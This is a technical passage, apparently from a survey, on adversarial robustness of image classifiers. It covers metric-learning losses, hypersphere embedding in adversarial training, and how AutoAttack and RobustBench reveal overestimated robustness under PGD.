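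The table compares the claims with the AutoAttack results on RobustBench. It includes a third approach, *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao et al., 2019), which adds a triplet loss to adversarial training. This loss compares three images at a time and requires the first to be closer in feature space to the image from its own class than to the image from another class.

| Defence | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the paper's own PGD test | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
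|---|---|---|---|---|
| separated hidden layers (Mustafa) | ResNet-110 | 89.16% | 27.2%, or 46.7% with adversarial training | 0.28% |
| ClusTR with one-step TRADES | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% | 74.0% | 0.00% |
| centre loss with PGD training | ResNet-32 | 80.89% | 53.5% to 55.0% | 43.48% |
| triplet loss with adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.21% | – | 47.41% |
| PGD training alone (Mądry) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 45.8% | 44.04% |

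It is unclear from RobustBench whether the network from Mustafa and colleagues had adversarial training. The ClusTR network is listed there as a wide one, whereas the paper used a ResNet-18, but the clean accuracy is the same to two decimal places. Neither uncertainty changes the conclusion much, since both networks were about as vulnerable to AutoAttack as an ordinary one. The defence from Mustafa and colleagues had passed the three checks, but their result was still false.

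The evidence of a benefit is strongest for the triplet loss. Its network has the same design as that of Mądry and colleagues and is 3.4 points more robust, with 0.9 points less clean accuracy. Other details of training may account for part of the difference. The centre loss cannot be compared in this way because RobustBench has no ResNet-32 trained with PGD and softmax. Its network came within 0.6 points of Mądry's despite being much smaller, which could be due to the centre loss or to better training in general.

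### Why distance in feature space is not enough

The budget limits how far an attacker can move the pixels. How far z moves as a result depends on the network. Suppose the features of a picture x are closer to their own centre μ₁ than to another centre μ₂. The boundary is the plane halfway between the two, and the distance from z to it is

( ‖z − μ₂‖² − ‖z − μ₁‖² ) / ( 2 × ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖ ).

If z lies exactly on μ₁, this is half the distance between the centres, D/2. Now let K be the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A change δ to the picture then moves z by at most K × ‖δ‖. To reach the boundary, the attacker needs K × ‖δ‖ to be at least D/2, so every change shorter than

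D / (2K)

is harmless. Alfarra and colleagues proved the general form of this result, for features anywhere on their own side of the boundary, and based ClusTR on it.

For example, the ten centres of norm 10 are about 14.9 apart, so a feature vector on its centre is 7.45 from the nearest boundary. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes to the image with an l2 length of up to 1.74. If the network stretches a change of that length by a factor of about 4.3 (7.45 / 1.74) towards another centre, the predicted class changes. The guarantee therefore covers the whole budget only if the network's Lipschitz constant K is below 4.3.

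The direct attack succeeded on more than 99% of the test pictures, which gives a rough check on this number. For every picture whose features began near their centre, the network must therefore have amplified the attacker's change by a factor of at least about 4.3.

Moving the centres further apart does not help by itself. If a developer doubles the norm of every centre to 20, D doubles, but the network can match the new centres by doubling all its features, which doubles K as well. D / (2K) then stays the same, and the new network classifies every picture, attacked or not, as the old one did.

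None of the losses in this section controls the stretch when training uses only clean images. The centre loss sets where the training images should land but does not constrain images close to them. ClusTR raises the numerator of the fraction above, which its developers say was their focus. They computed exact safe distances only for tiny networks on artificial data, where they could estimate K closely. Mustafa and colleagues had a similar guarantee that the classifier is safe if the margin between classes is more than twice the distance an attack can move the features. Their loss widens the margin but does not limit the movement.

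Training on attacked pictures limits how far an attack can move the feature vector z. If the centre loss pulls the vectors of a clean picture and its attacked version towards the same centre, it also keeps them close to each other. Pang and colleagues point out that the sum of the two squared distances to the centre is always at least half the squared distance between the two vectors, so lowering the sum also lowers the upper limit on how far this attack moved z. The limit holds only for the changes that the training attack finds. If that attack is weak, z may remain as sensitive as before to changes in other directions.

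## Hypersphere embedding joined to adversarial training, 2020

The centre loss pulls each feature vector towards a fixed point, so both the direction and the length of the vector matter. Hypersphere embedding, a technique from face recognition, scales every feature vector to the same length, so only direction decides the class. The scaled vectors all lie on the surface of a sphere, called a hypersphere in more than three dimensions. In *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, Pang and colleagues built the technique into adversarial training, both in the attack and in the loss that updates the weights.

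### Angles in face recognition

A face recognition system often has to deal with people who are not in its training data, as when an airport gate compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph. The network's last layer has one list of weights for each person in the training set, so it cannot identify anyone else. The developer therefore removes that layer and compares the feature vectors of the two images, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

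Ordinary softmax training does not work on angles alone. Without the bias, the logit of class l is a product of three numbers:

W_l · z = ‖W_l‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θ_l,

where ‖W_l‖ is the length of the class's weight vector, ‖z‖ the length of the feature vector, and θ_l the angle between the two. In the cat example from the opening section, z = (2, 1) has a length of 2.24, and the three weight vectors all happen to have a length of 1.12. The table shows the cosines before and after the attack.

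| Class | Cosine, original | Cosine, altered |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| dog | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| truck | −0.60 | −0.20 |

The attack hardly changed the length of z, which went from 2.24 to 2.28. It succeeded by turning z away from the cat weights and towards the dog weights.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *SphereFace*, set every weight vector to length one and every bias to zero. Class 1 then beats class 2 whenever cos θ₁ is greater than cos θ₂, whatever the length of z. They also made training stricter by multiplying the angle to the true class by a whole number m, so that a picture of class 1 has to satisfy

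cos(mθ₁) > cos θ₂.

Suppose m is 2 and the two weight vectors are 90° apart. A feature vector lying between them must now be within 30° of its own weight vector instead of 45°. The same holds for the other class, which leaves a 30° gap in the middle.

This kind of margin has two drawbacks. The cosine starts to rise again once mθ₁ passes 180°, so Liu and colleagues had to replace it with a piecewise decreasing function. The gap also shrinks when two classes lie close together, to 10° for weight vectors 30° apart, although a system most needs to separate people who look similar. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) lists unstable training as SphereFace's main weakness.

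SphereFace left the length of z free during training. Face verification systems already normalised feature vectors when comparing them, and *NormFace* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) studied the effect of normalising them during training too. It reports that training this way is difficult, even though normalisation has a well-defined gradient, and proposes a softmax loss that works on cosines. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017) also holds the features on a sphere of fixed radius, and gives bounds on the radius.

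*CosFace* (Wang, Wang et al., 2018) normalises both vectors and subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of multiplying the angle. *ArcFace* (2018) adds the margin to the angle. The table compares the four losses for two classes.

| Loss | Weight vectors | Feature vectors | Condition for class 1 in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | length one | any length | cos(mθ₁) > cos θ₂ |
| NormFace | fixed length | fixed length | cos θ₁ > cos θ₂ |
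| CosFace | fixed length | fixed length | cos θ₁ − m > cos θ₂ |
| ArcFace | fixed length | fixed length | cos(θ₁ + m) > cos θ₂ |

The CosFace paper also explains why a subtracted margin needs feature normalisation. Early in training, the cosines of the two classes are about equal, so the true class is not yet ahead by m. If the length of z is free, the network can lower the loss by shrinking z, which reduces the shortfall without changing the direction of z. If the length is fixed, the network can reduce the shortfall only by turning z.

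Margin losses of this type still gave the best results in face recognition in 2025, according to Kim and colleagues.

Others had connected angles with adversarial robustness before 2020. Pang and colleagues cite *Deep hyperspherical defense against adversarial perturbations*, which Weiyang Liu, SphereFace's first author, and five colleagues submitted to ICLR in 2018. The triplet loss of Mao and colleagues, described in the previous section, also measures distance by angle. But selecting suitable groups of three images for triplet training takes time and can favour some classes when the data are unbalanced. Hypersphere embedding avoids this selection by comparing each image with the class weights, which the network does anyway.

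### Why the cosines need a scale

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, and this range is too narrow for a softmax. Suppose that a network with ten classes is as good as it can be. Every feature vector points exactly along the weight vector of its class, and the ten weight vectors are as far apart as possible, in the same arrangement as the fixed centres of the previous section. The cosine is then 1 for the true class and −1/9 for each of the others. If the network used the cosines as logits, the probability of the true class would be

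e^1 / (e^1 + 9 × e^(−1/9)) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 8.05) = 0.25.

The loss could never fall below −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, even for a perfect network. Training would treat well-placed images almost like badly placed ones.

The remedy is to multiply all the cosines by a constant s, the scale, before the softmax. With s = 15 the logits are 15 and about −1.7, and the nine wrong classes together get a probability of about 5 × 10^−7. Wang and colleagues worked out how large s must be for the true class to reach a probability P among C classes:

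s ≥ ((C − 1) / C) × ln( (C − 1) × P / (1 − P) ).

For P = 0.99, this gives a required scale that rises with the number of classes, from 6.1 with ten to 11.5 with a thousand and 13.8 with ten thousand.

*Unifying Margin Based Softmax Losses in Face Recognition* (2023) describes the scale as a softmax temperature, whose effect had misled researchers about defensive distillation. In the distilled and centre-loss networks, probabilities had rounded to zero, leaving attacks without a gradient. Normalisation prevents this at moderate scales. With s = 15, two logits can differ by at most 30, and e^−30 is about 10^−13, which a computer can still represent.

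A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, warned that the change Pang and colleagues' paper makes to the logits can raise accuracy under PGD without making a network more robust, and asked for tests with stronger attacks.

### Where the normalised output enters

As the previous section showed, a network can move its class centres apart by lengthening all its features, which does not improve robustness. Fixing the length prevents this, but it does not limit how far a small change to the pixels can rotate the feature vector z. A change of the same size also rotates a short z further than a long one. Hypersphere embedding therefore still needs adversarial training to control this rotation.

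Pang and colleagues define hypersphere embedding as three operations:

- Feature normalisation divides z by its length and multiplies it by s.
- Weight normalisation divides each class's weight vector by its length. The biases disappear.
- The angular margin subtracts m from the cosine of the true class, in the training loss only.

They use the CosFace form of the margin, so the training loss for a picture of class y is

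−ln [ e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( e^(s(cos θ_y − m)) + sum over l ≠ y of e^(s cos θ_l) ) ].

With s = 15 and no margin, the logits of the unaltered cat picture are 15 for cat, 12 for dog and −9 for truck. The probability of cat is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. A margin of 0.2 lowers the cat logit to 15 × (1 − 0.2) = 12, so cat and dog tie and the loss rises to 0.69. Because z already points exactly along the cat weights, the main way to lower the loss is to move the cat and dog weights apart, since their cosine of 0.8 is too high for this margin.

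Another reviewer could not see how the mechanism differed from CosFace. The loss is the same, but its use inside adversarial training, where the attack has its own objective, is new. In the table, q(x) denotes the normalised network's output probabilities, and "CE" denotes cross-entropy.

| Method | The attack raises | Training lowers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | CE between q(x′) and the true class | the same, with the margin |
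| logit pairing | CE between q(x′) and the true class | CE with the margin on clean and attacked pictures, plus the distance between their scaled cosines |
| TRADES | CE between q(x′) and q(x) | CE with the margin on the clean picture, plus the weighted CE between q(x′) and q(x) |

The margin is subtracted from the true-class cosine, so it appears only in loss terms that refer to the true class. The second term of TRADES has no margin because it compares two outputs of the network. A reviewer noted that this term should use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of cross-entropy. The two differ by a term that depends only on the clean image, so the choice doesn't affect the attack, though it can affect training.

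The PGD training loop otherwise stays the same. Each attack step multiplies the cosines by s and follows the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy. The loss for the weight update also subtracts m from the true class's cosine before scaling.

At test time there is no margin, and the network returns the class with the highest cosine.

### Attack steps and feature length

Pang and colleagues claim four benefits from the combination. One is that an attack on the normalised network needs fewer steps, because no part of a step goes toward changing the length of z.

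The argument starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels, which is a sum over the wrong classes. Suppose that one wrong class, say dog, has nearly all of the remaining probability. The attack then follows

−∇(V · z), where V = W_cat − W_dog.

Let φ be the angle between V and z. Without biases, cat leads dog as long as φ is below 90°, that is, as long as cos φ is positive. Writing the product as lengths and a cosine, V · z = ‖V‖ × ‖z‖ × cos φ, and applying the product rule gives

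∇(V · z) = ‖V‖ × ( cos φ × ∇‖z‖ + ‖z‖ × ∇cos φ ).

The term with ∇‖z‖ makes the attack shorten z. This narrows cat's lead but cannot reverse it, because length does not affect the sign of V · z. When the network normalises its features, the length is constant and this term vanishes, so the attack follows −∇cos φ alone and uses the whole step to turn z.

A small step of fixed size changes a quantity most when it follows that quantity's gradient. A normalised attack therefore lowers cos φ at least as much per step as an unnormalised one. Pang and colleagues conclude that the normalised attack brings cos φ below zero in fewer steps.

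The conclusion does not quite follow. In the cat example, V = (0.5, −0.5) and the boundary is the line where the two entries of z are equal. The table compares two steps of length 0.1 that an attacker could take if it could move z itself.

| Step | cos φ afterwards | Distance to the boundary afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.316 | 0.707 |
| against V (without normalisation) | 0.275 | 0.607 |
| at right angles to z (with normalisation) | 0.274 | 0.612 |

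The normalised step lowers the cosine slightly more but leaves z slightly further from the boundary. If both attacks continue, the unnormalised one crosses the boundary first because it takes the shortest route. In a real network, the attacker changes pixels and the network's layers determine how z changes, so only a test can show which attack is faster. A reviewer also objected that the analysis covers a single step and may not represent a multi-step attack.

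Another reviewer wrote that the submitted paper never confirmed the claim, and that the gains in robustness might have a different cause, such as more tightly grouped features. In the published version, Pang and colleagues tested the claim directly by attacking an ordinarily trained network with and without normalising the features in the attack's objective.

| Attack | Accuracy, features as they are | Accuracy, features normalised in the attack |
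|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 67.09% | 62.89% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 50.37% | 33.75% |

The normalised attack is clearly more efficient here, and the difference is large after two steps. However, normalising also changes the size of the logits, which can itself help an attack, as the work on defensive distillation showed. The test therefore supports the practical claim better than it supports the explanation.

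Pang and colleagues trained networks with and without hypersphere embedding, using one to seven PGD steps, and tested each with twenty. A network with hypersphere embedding trained on three steps was more robust than one without it trained on seven. Using three steps instead of seven halves the number of gradient computations, and so roughly halves the training time.

### Hard examples

Lengthening z for pictures that the network already classifies correctly is also an easy way to keep lowering the total training loss. If z for the clean cat picture doubles in length but keeps its direction, the loss falls from 0.49 to 0.31 (ignoring the biases). For the attacked picture, where dog has the highest score, the same change raises the loss from 0.83 to 0.91. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in face recognition, where easy photographs get much longer feature vectors than hard ones.

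The gradient with respect to the network's weights, like the gradient with respect to the pixels, has one term for the length of z and one for the angle. Feature normalisation removes the length term. Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, pictures that the network has learned well then add little to the weight updates, and hard pictures dominate. In adversarial training, most of the hard pictures are the attacked ones. Pang and colleagues compare this to curriculum learning, in which a network learns from easy examples before hard ones.

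To check this, they measured the weight gradient on attacked images and on the clean originals after 70 passes through the data. The ratio of the attacked gradient's size to the clean one's was higher with hypersphere embedding, which fits the argument but does not show that the extra weight is useful. A reviewer asked why focusing more on hard examples should always help, since some training images are hard even for people to recognise.

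The cosine also introduces a bias, because the size of its slope is the sine of the angle φ, which is largest at 90° and falls to zero at 180°. An attacked picture at the boundary has φ close to 90° and gets nearly full weight. One that the attack has pushed to 150° is a stronger adversarial example but gets only half the weight, since sin 150° is 0.5. Ordinary curriculum learning could return to such a picture later, but adversarial training uses each attacked picture once and then makes a new one.

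Pang and colleagues therefore tried a variant, modified hypersphere embedding (m-HE), which replaces each cosine with minus the angle so that the slope is the same everywhere. A reviewer thought the variant did not fit well with the rest of the paper, and saw only a negligible improvement with PGD training and none with logit pairing or TRADES.

### Class bias and margins

Weight normalisation is meant to reduce bias between classes. Unbalanced training data can cause this bias, because a class with more pictures tends to get a longer weight vector, which raises its logit for every input that resembles the class. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so its bias must come from the attack. An untargeted attack on a picture of a dog usually changes the prediction to "cat" rather than "plane", because dog features lie closer to cat features than to plane features.

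Each training step moves a class's weight vector towards the features of that class's images and away from the features of images the network wrongly assigns to it. An attacked image of a dog has features on the cat side of the boundary, and the network gives "dog" a low probability, so the image has a large effect on the dog weights. They move towards the cat weights in both length and direction, then later images pull them back, so the weights oscillate during training. Weight normalisation fixes their length, so only their direction can oscillate. This account is plausible, but normalising the weights alone did not raise accuracy under attack, so any benefit seems to depend on normalising the features too.

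The last claimed benefit is a wider gap between classes. With ten evenly spread weight vectors, each pair is 96.4° apart and the boundary lies halfway, at 48.2°. A margin of 0.2 moves the point where two classes tie in the training loss to 40.5° from the correct weight vector. Features that meet this margin are therefore at least 7.7° from the real boundary, and an attacker must rotate them at least that far to change the prediction.

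Wang and colleagues derived an upper limit for the margin m from the ideal case in which every feature vector lies on its class's weight vector. The limit is 1 minus the highest cosine between any two weight vectors. For ten evenly spread weight vectors, it is 1 + 1/9, or about 1.11. Pang and colleagues found that far smaller margins worked best. Under TRADES, a margin of 0.2 gave slightly higher robust accuracy than no margin, and 0.5 lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Features of attacked images are spread much more widely than the ideal case assumes, so the network probably cannot meet a large margin.

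### Results on CIFAR-10

For their main comparison, Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10, a wide residual network that many of the earlier results used. The training attack took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. They trained for 100 passes through the data, dividing the learning rate by ten after the 75th and 90th. Hypersphere embedding used a scale of 15 and a margin of 0.2. The penalty weight was 6 for TRADES and 0.5 for logit pairing.

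The table gives accuracy at a test budget of 0.031. "HE" stands for hypersphere embedding. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that reaches a decision boundary.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.75% | 53.97% | 51.63% | 59.70% | 57.26% |
| PGD training + HE | 86.19% | 59.36% | 57.59% | 63.77% | 61.56% |
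| logit pairing | 87.18% | 52.29% | 50.13% | 58.99% | 59.40% |
| logit pairing + HE | 89.91% | 57.69% | 51.78% | 65.08% | 65.19% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 56.48% | 54.84% | 61.02% | 60.70% |
| TRADES + HE | 84.88% | 62.02% | 60.75% | 65.69% | 60.48% |

Under 20 steps of PGD, hypersphere embedding raised the robust accuracy of all three methods by 5.4 to 5.5 points. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points with PGD training and rose with the other two. Most earlier gains in robustness had lowered clean accuracy by more than this. In the same experiments, TRADES alone raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points over PGD training but lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points.

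Increasing the attack from 20 to 500 steps reduced the advantage of hypersphere embedding from 5.4 points to 1.7 when it was combined with logit pairing. With PGD training and TRADES, the advantage stayed just below six points.

The DeepFool results for TRADES are another reason for caution about the PGD results. Without hypersphere embedding, DeepFool left accuracy about six points higher than 500 steps of PGD did. With hypersphere embedding, DeepFool was the strongest attack in the table, and the two TRADES networks did almost equally well against it. PGD may therefore have missed adversarial examples on the normalised network that it would have found on the unnormalised one. Pang and colleagues also ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it lowered each network's accuracy by no more than four points, so it is a poor test of their robustness.

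The scale strongly affected both clean and robust accuracy. The next table shows results for TRADES with hypersphere embedding and a margin of 0.2, alongside the highest probability each scale allows with ten evenly spread classes.

| Scale s | Highest probability of the true class | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 89.34% | 50.33% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 85.70% | 58.75% |
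| 10 | 0.9999 | 85.30% | 60.17% |
| 15 | above 0.999999 | 84.88% | 62.02% |
| 20 | above 0.999999 | 77.67% | 57.51% |

A scale of 1 still gives a usable classifier, because the classifier picks the class with the highest cosine, however small the margin. Clean accuracy is best at this scale and robust accuracy is worst. Raising the scale from 1 to 15 lowers clean accuracy and improves robust accuracy, a tradeoff much like the one controlled by the weight in TRADES. At 20, both fall. Developers who apply the method to another dataset have to search for the scale again. A reviewer asked whether there was any rule of thumb for choosing it.

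Replacing cosines with angles made little difference on CIFAR-10. With a margin of 0.1, the angle version, m-HE, raised the accuracy of PGD training under a 20-step attack from 59.36% to 59.90% and lowered that of TRADES from 62.02% to 61.83%. Pang and colleagues found that m-HE worked better than the cosine version for methods that train only on adversarial images, including Free and Fast adversarial training, and generally worse for methods that also train on clean images.

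### ImageNet, training time and corrupted pictures

On ImageNet, Pang and colleagues combined hypersphere embedding with Free adversarial training, which uses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update. They trained for 90 passes with four updates per batch and a budget of 4/255. The table gives accuracy under 50 steps of PGD for four networks.

| Network | Free training | Free training + HE | Gain |
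|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.39% | 39.85% | 8.5 points |
| ResNet-152 | 35.87% | 42.60% | 6.7 points |
| WRN-50-2 | 35.38% | 43.47% | 8.1 points |
| WRN-101-2 | 38.23% | 45.04% | 6.8 points |

These gains are larger than those on CIFAR-10. ResNet-50 with hypersphere embedding was more robust than the much larger WRN-101-2 without it. Clean accuracy on the three larger networks rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

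The scale for ImageNet was 10, lower than for CIFAR-10, though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. By the bound from CosFace, a scale of 10 limits the probability of the true class to about 0.96 when there are a thousand evenly spread classes. The good results suggest that robust training does not need the near-certain probabilities that the bound is designed to allow. In any case, PGD-trained networks give far lower probabilities than that to most attacked images.

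Pang and colleagues report that the three operations added negligible training time, even with Fast adversarial training. The operations affect only the last layer, which is a tiny part of the computation in a deep network.

The final tests used corrupted images instead of adversarial ones. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain test images with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The table gives the average accuracy.

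| Dataset | Training | Without HE | With HE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | PGD training | 77.23% | 77.29% |
| CIFAR-10-C | logit pairing | 77.73% | 80.55% |
| CIFAR-10-C | TRADES | 75.36% | 75.78% |
| ImageNet-C | Free training | 28.22% | 30.04% |

Adding hypersphere embedding changed accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by less than half a point for PGD training and TRADES. Logit pairing gained 2.8 points, but its accuracy on uncorrupted images also rose by 2.7, so the network was better in general and not especially resistant to corruption. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose for blur, weather effects and digital distortions but fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points on average for the three kinds of random noise.

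## Hypersphere embedding under stronger attacks

Hypersphere embedding raised accuracy under PGD by more than five points. But it also changes the size of the logits, which affects PGD's success, so some of the gain may come from a weaker attack. A better test uses attacks that work equally well whatever the size of the logits. The best known are in AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in the same year.

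### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein traced many overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step, the loss levels off after a few iterations, so hundreds of further steps add little. The best step size also differs between networks.

Their version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size itself. The first step is twice the perturbation budget, enough to carry a colour value from one limit to the other. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

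- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The highest loss found has not improved since the last check, and the attack did not halve the step size then.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the best image found so far. It explores the permitted range with large steps early on, then searches near the best point with smaller ones.

Croce and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

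−( Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Z_i ) / ( Z_(1) − Z_(3) ).

Here Z_y is the logit of the true class, and Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the true class's lead, which Carlini and Wagner had already used. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the picture.

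The table compares both losses on the cat picture from the opening section. Its last column is the dog class's share of the total probability that the network assigns to wrong classes. This share matters because the cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability.

| Logits for cat, dog and truck | Cross-entropy | DLR | Dog's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.0, −1.0 | 0.49 | −0.14 | 95% |
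| the same, times 100 | 2 × 10^−22 | −0.14 | 100% |
| the same, divided by 100 | 1.09 | −0.14 | 51% |
| after the attack: 2.3, 2.5, 0.0 | 0.84 | +0.08 | 92% |

The classifiers in the first three rows agree on every picture. When the logits are too large, the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes, as it did with defensive distillation. When they are too small, the gradient remains, but it pushes the image nearly as much towards truck, which has no chance of becoming the predicted class, as towards dog.

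AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the pictures that survived the earlier ones:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, run once for each of nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes there are.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a decision boundary. It also tries nine wrong classes.
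4. Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with up to 5,000 queries.

FAB uses differences between logits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) proves that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant or adding a constant to them does not change the attack's result.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested. For the other model, the result was 0.03 points higher. The drop was more than ten points for thirteen of these models, including eight where it was more than thirty. Robust accuracy was also lower than reported for all nine randomised models, by more than ten points for seven of them.

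The new loss, DLR, lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD's new step rule did. Averaged over the 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered it to 54.00%, and Auto-PGD with DLR lowered it to 48.53%. The difference between losses was much larger for the centre-loss network trained without attacks, which kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted DLR version.

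### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench, which Bunzel calls the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, tests defences with AutoAttack and ranks them by their lowest known robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the picture is generally not zero.
- The classifier makes no random choices at test time.
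- It does not run an optimisation loop to classify a picture.

These conditions rule out many defences with obfuscated gradients, for which no standard test works reliably. Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained weights, so that the organisers can repeat the tests. A classifier with hypersphere embedding meets all three conditions, because dividing a vector by its length is an ordinary calculation with a usable gradient.

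A fixed set of attacks can still miss adversarial examples. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. If another attack gives a lower figure, RobustBench lists that figure in a separate column and ranks the defence by it. Talluri reports that a later attack, margin decomposition, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The AutoAttack figures remain upper bounds on robust accuracy, but they come from the same test for every entry.

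### The gain under different attacks

Pang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with several attacks besides PGD. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding hypersphere embedding to each training method.

| Attack | PGD training | Logit pairing | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | +5.4 | +5.4 | +5.5 |
| PGD with momentum (MIM), 20 steps | +5.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
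| feature attack | +0.5 | −0.9 | +3.0 |
| FAB | +3.2 | +1.3 | −0.1 |
| SPSA, 80 steps | +0.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| NES, 80 steps | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The gain is above five points for the two attacks that use the cross-entropy loss, and at most 3.2 for the others. For SPSA and for NES, a similar black-box attack, Pang and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Both attacks are weak and left every network above 63% accuracy, so their results are little evidence of how robust the networks are. But they show that the five-point gain disappears when the attacker uses a different loss.

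The best estimate of each network's robustness is its lowest accuracy under any attack. Hypersphere embedding raises this figure from 51.23% to 52.54% for PGD training and leaves it about the same for TRADES (53.58% without, 53.50% with). For logit pairing, it lowers the figure from 49.55% to 48.64% but raises clean accuracy by 2.7 points.

The 52.54% figure comes from an adaptive attack. To rule out masked gradients, Pang and colleagues ran PGD on the full training loss, including the scale of 15 and the margin of 0.2.

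| Attack | PGD training | PGD training + HE, standard attack | PGD training + HE, attack on the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.97% | 59.36% | 55.25% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.63% | 57.59% | 52.54% |

The adaptive attack reduced the gain from 5.4 points to 1.3 at 20 steps, and from 6.0 to 0.9 at 500. Pang and colleagues emphasise that the network still did better than the one without hypersphere embedding, but roughly four fifths of the gain under PGD depended on which loss the attacker used.

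### Flat probabilities as an explanation

The standard PGD test uses the cross-entropy of the network's output, which Pang and colleagues define as the softmax of the cosines, without the scale used in the training loss. The logits therefore all lie between −1 and 1, so the probabilities are nearly equal, as in the third row of the cat table.

Suppose the cosine for a picture is 0.6 for the true class, cat, 0.5 for dog and −0.14 for each of the other eight classes. With bare cosines, dog has only 19% of the wrong-class probability, so about four fifths of the weight the attack gives to wrong classes goes to the eight with much lower cosines. With the cosines multiplied by 15, dog's share is over 99.9%, and the attack moves the picture almost straight towards the nearest boundary. Dividing the centre-loss network's logits had caused the same problem as bare cosines, by sending the attack towards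 the average of the wrong centres.

The scale is the most likely reason that accuracy fell from 59.36% to 55.25% when the attack used the training loss. The margin cannot explain the drop. Subtracting m from the true class's cosine raises the probabilities of all the wrong classes by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. The sign of each gradient component, which is all that PGD uses, also stays the same. If the standard test had already included the scale, the two attacks would therefore have taken the same steps apart from their random starts. This explanation is inferred from the formulas and the reported accuracies, as Pang and colleagues do not discuss the cause.

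A measurement by Croce and colleagues indicates that the released hypersphere network returns unscaled cosines. They computed calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence in its answers and its accuracy. It was 4% for an ordinary network, 21% on average for the robust networks in their collection, and 70% for the hypersphere network. That network's clean accuracy is about 85%, so its average confidence must be about 15%. With ten evenly spread classes, unscaled cosines allow a confidence of at most 25%, whereas a scale of 15 would allow almost 100%.

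The ablation, in which Pang and colleagues applied the parts of the method separately to PGD training, fits as well.

| Added to PGD training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 86.75% | 53.97% |
| feature normalisation | 86.43% | 54.46% |
| weight normalisation | 87.28% | 53.93% |
| both | 86.20% | 58.95% |
| both, with the margin | 86.19% | 59.36% |

If only the features or only the class weights are normalised to length one, the network can still produce large logits by lengthening the other. Normalising both confines the logits to the range from −1 to 1 and makes them pure cosines. Accuracy under PGD jumps only when both are normalised, which could be because bounded logits weaken the attack or because training on angles improves robustness. Repeating the ablation with AutoAttack would distinguish between the two explanations.

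PGD has shown the same weakness against other defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that gives some training images more weight than others. Multiplying the trained network's logits by 10 before the softmax made PGD more effective. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) rescaled the logits of a TRADES network by factors from a thousandth to a thousand, and the network's accuracy under PGD changed markedly.

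Even with rescaled logits, PGD can be a weaker attack than AutoAttack. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), a new defence had higher accuracy under PGD with rescaled logits than under AutoAttack. The hypersphere network's 52.54% accuracy may therefore still overestimate its robustness.

### AutoAttack without a matched baseline

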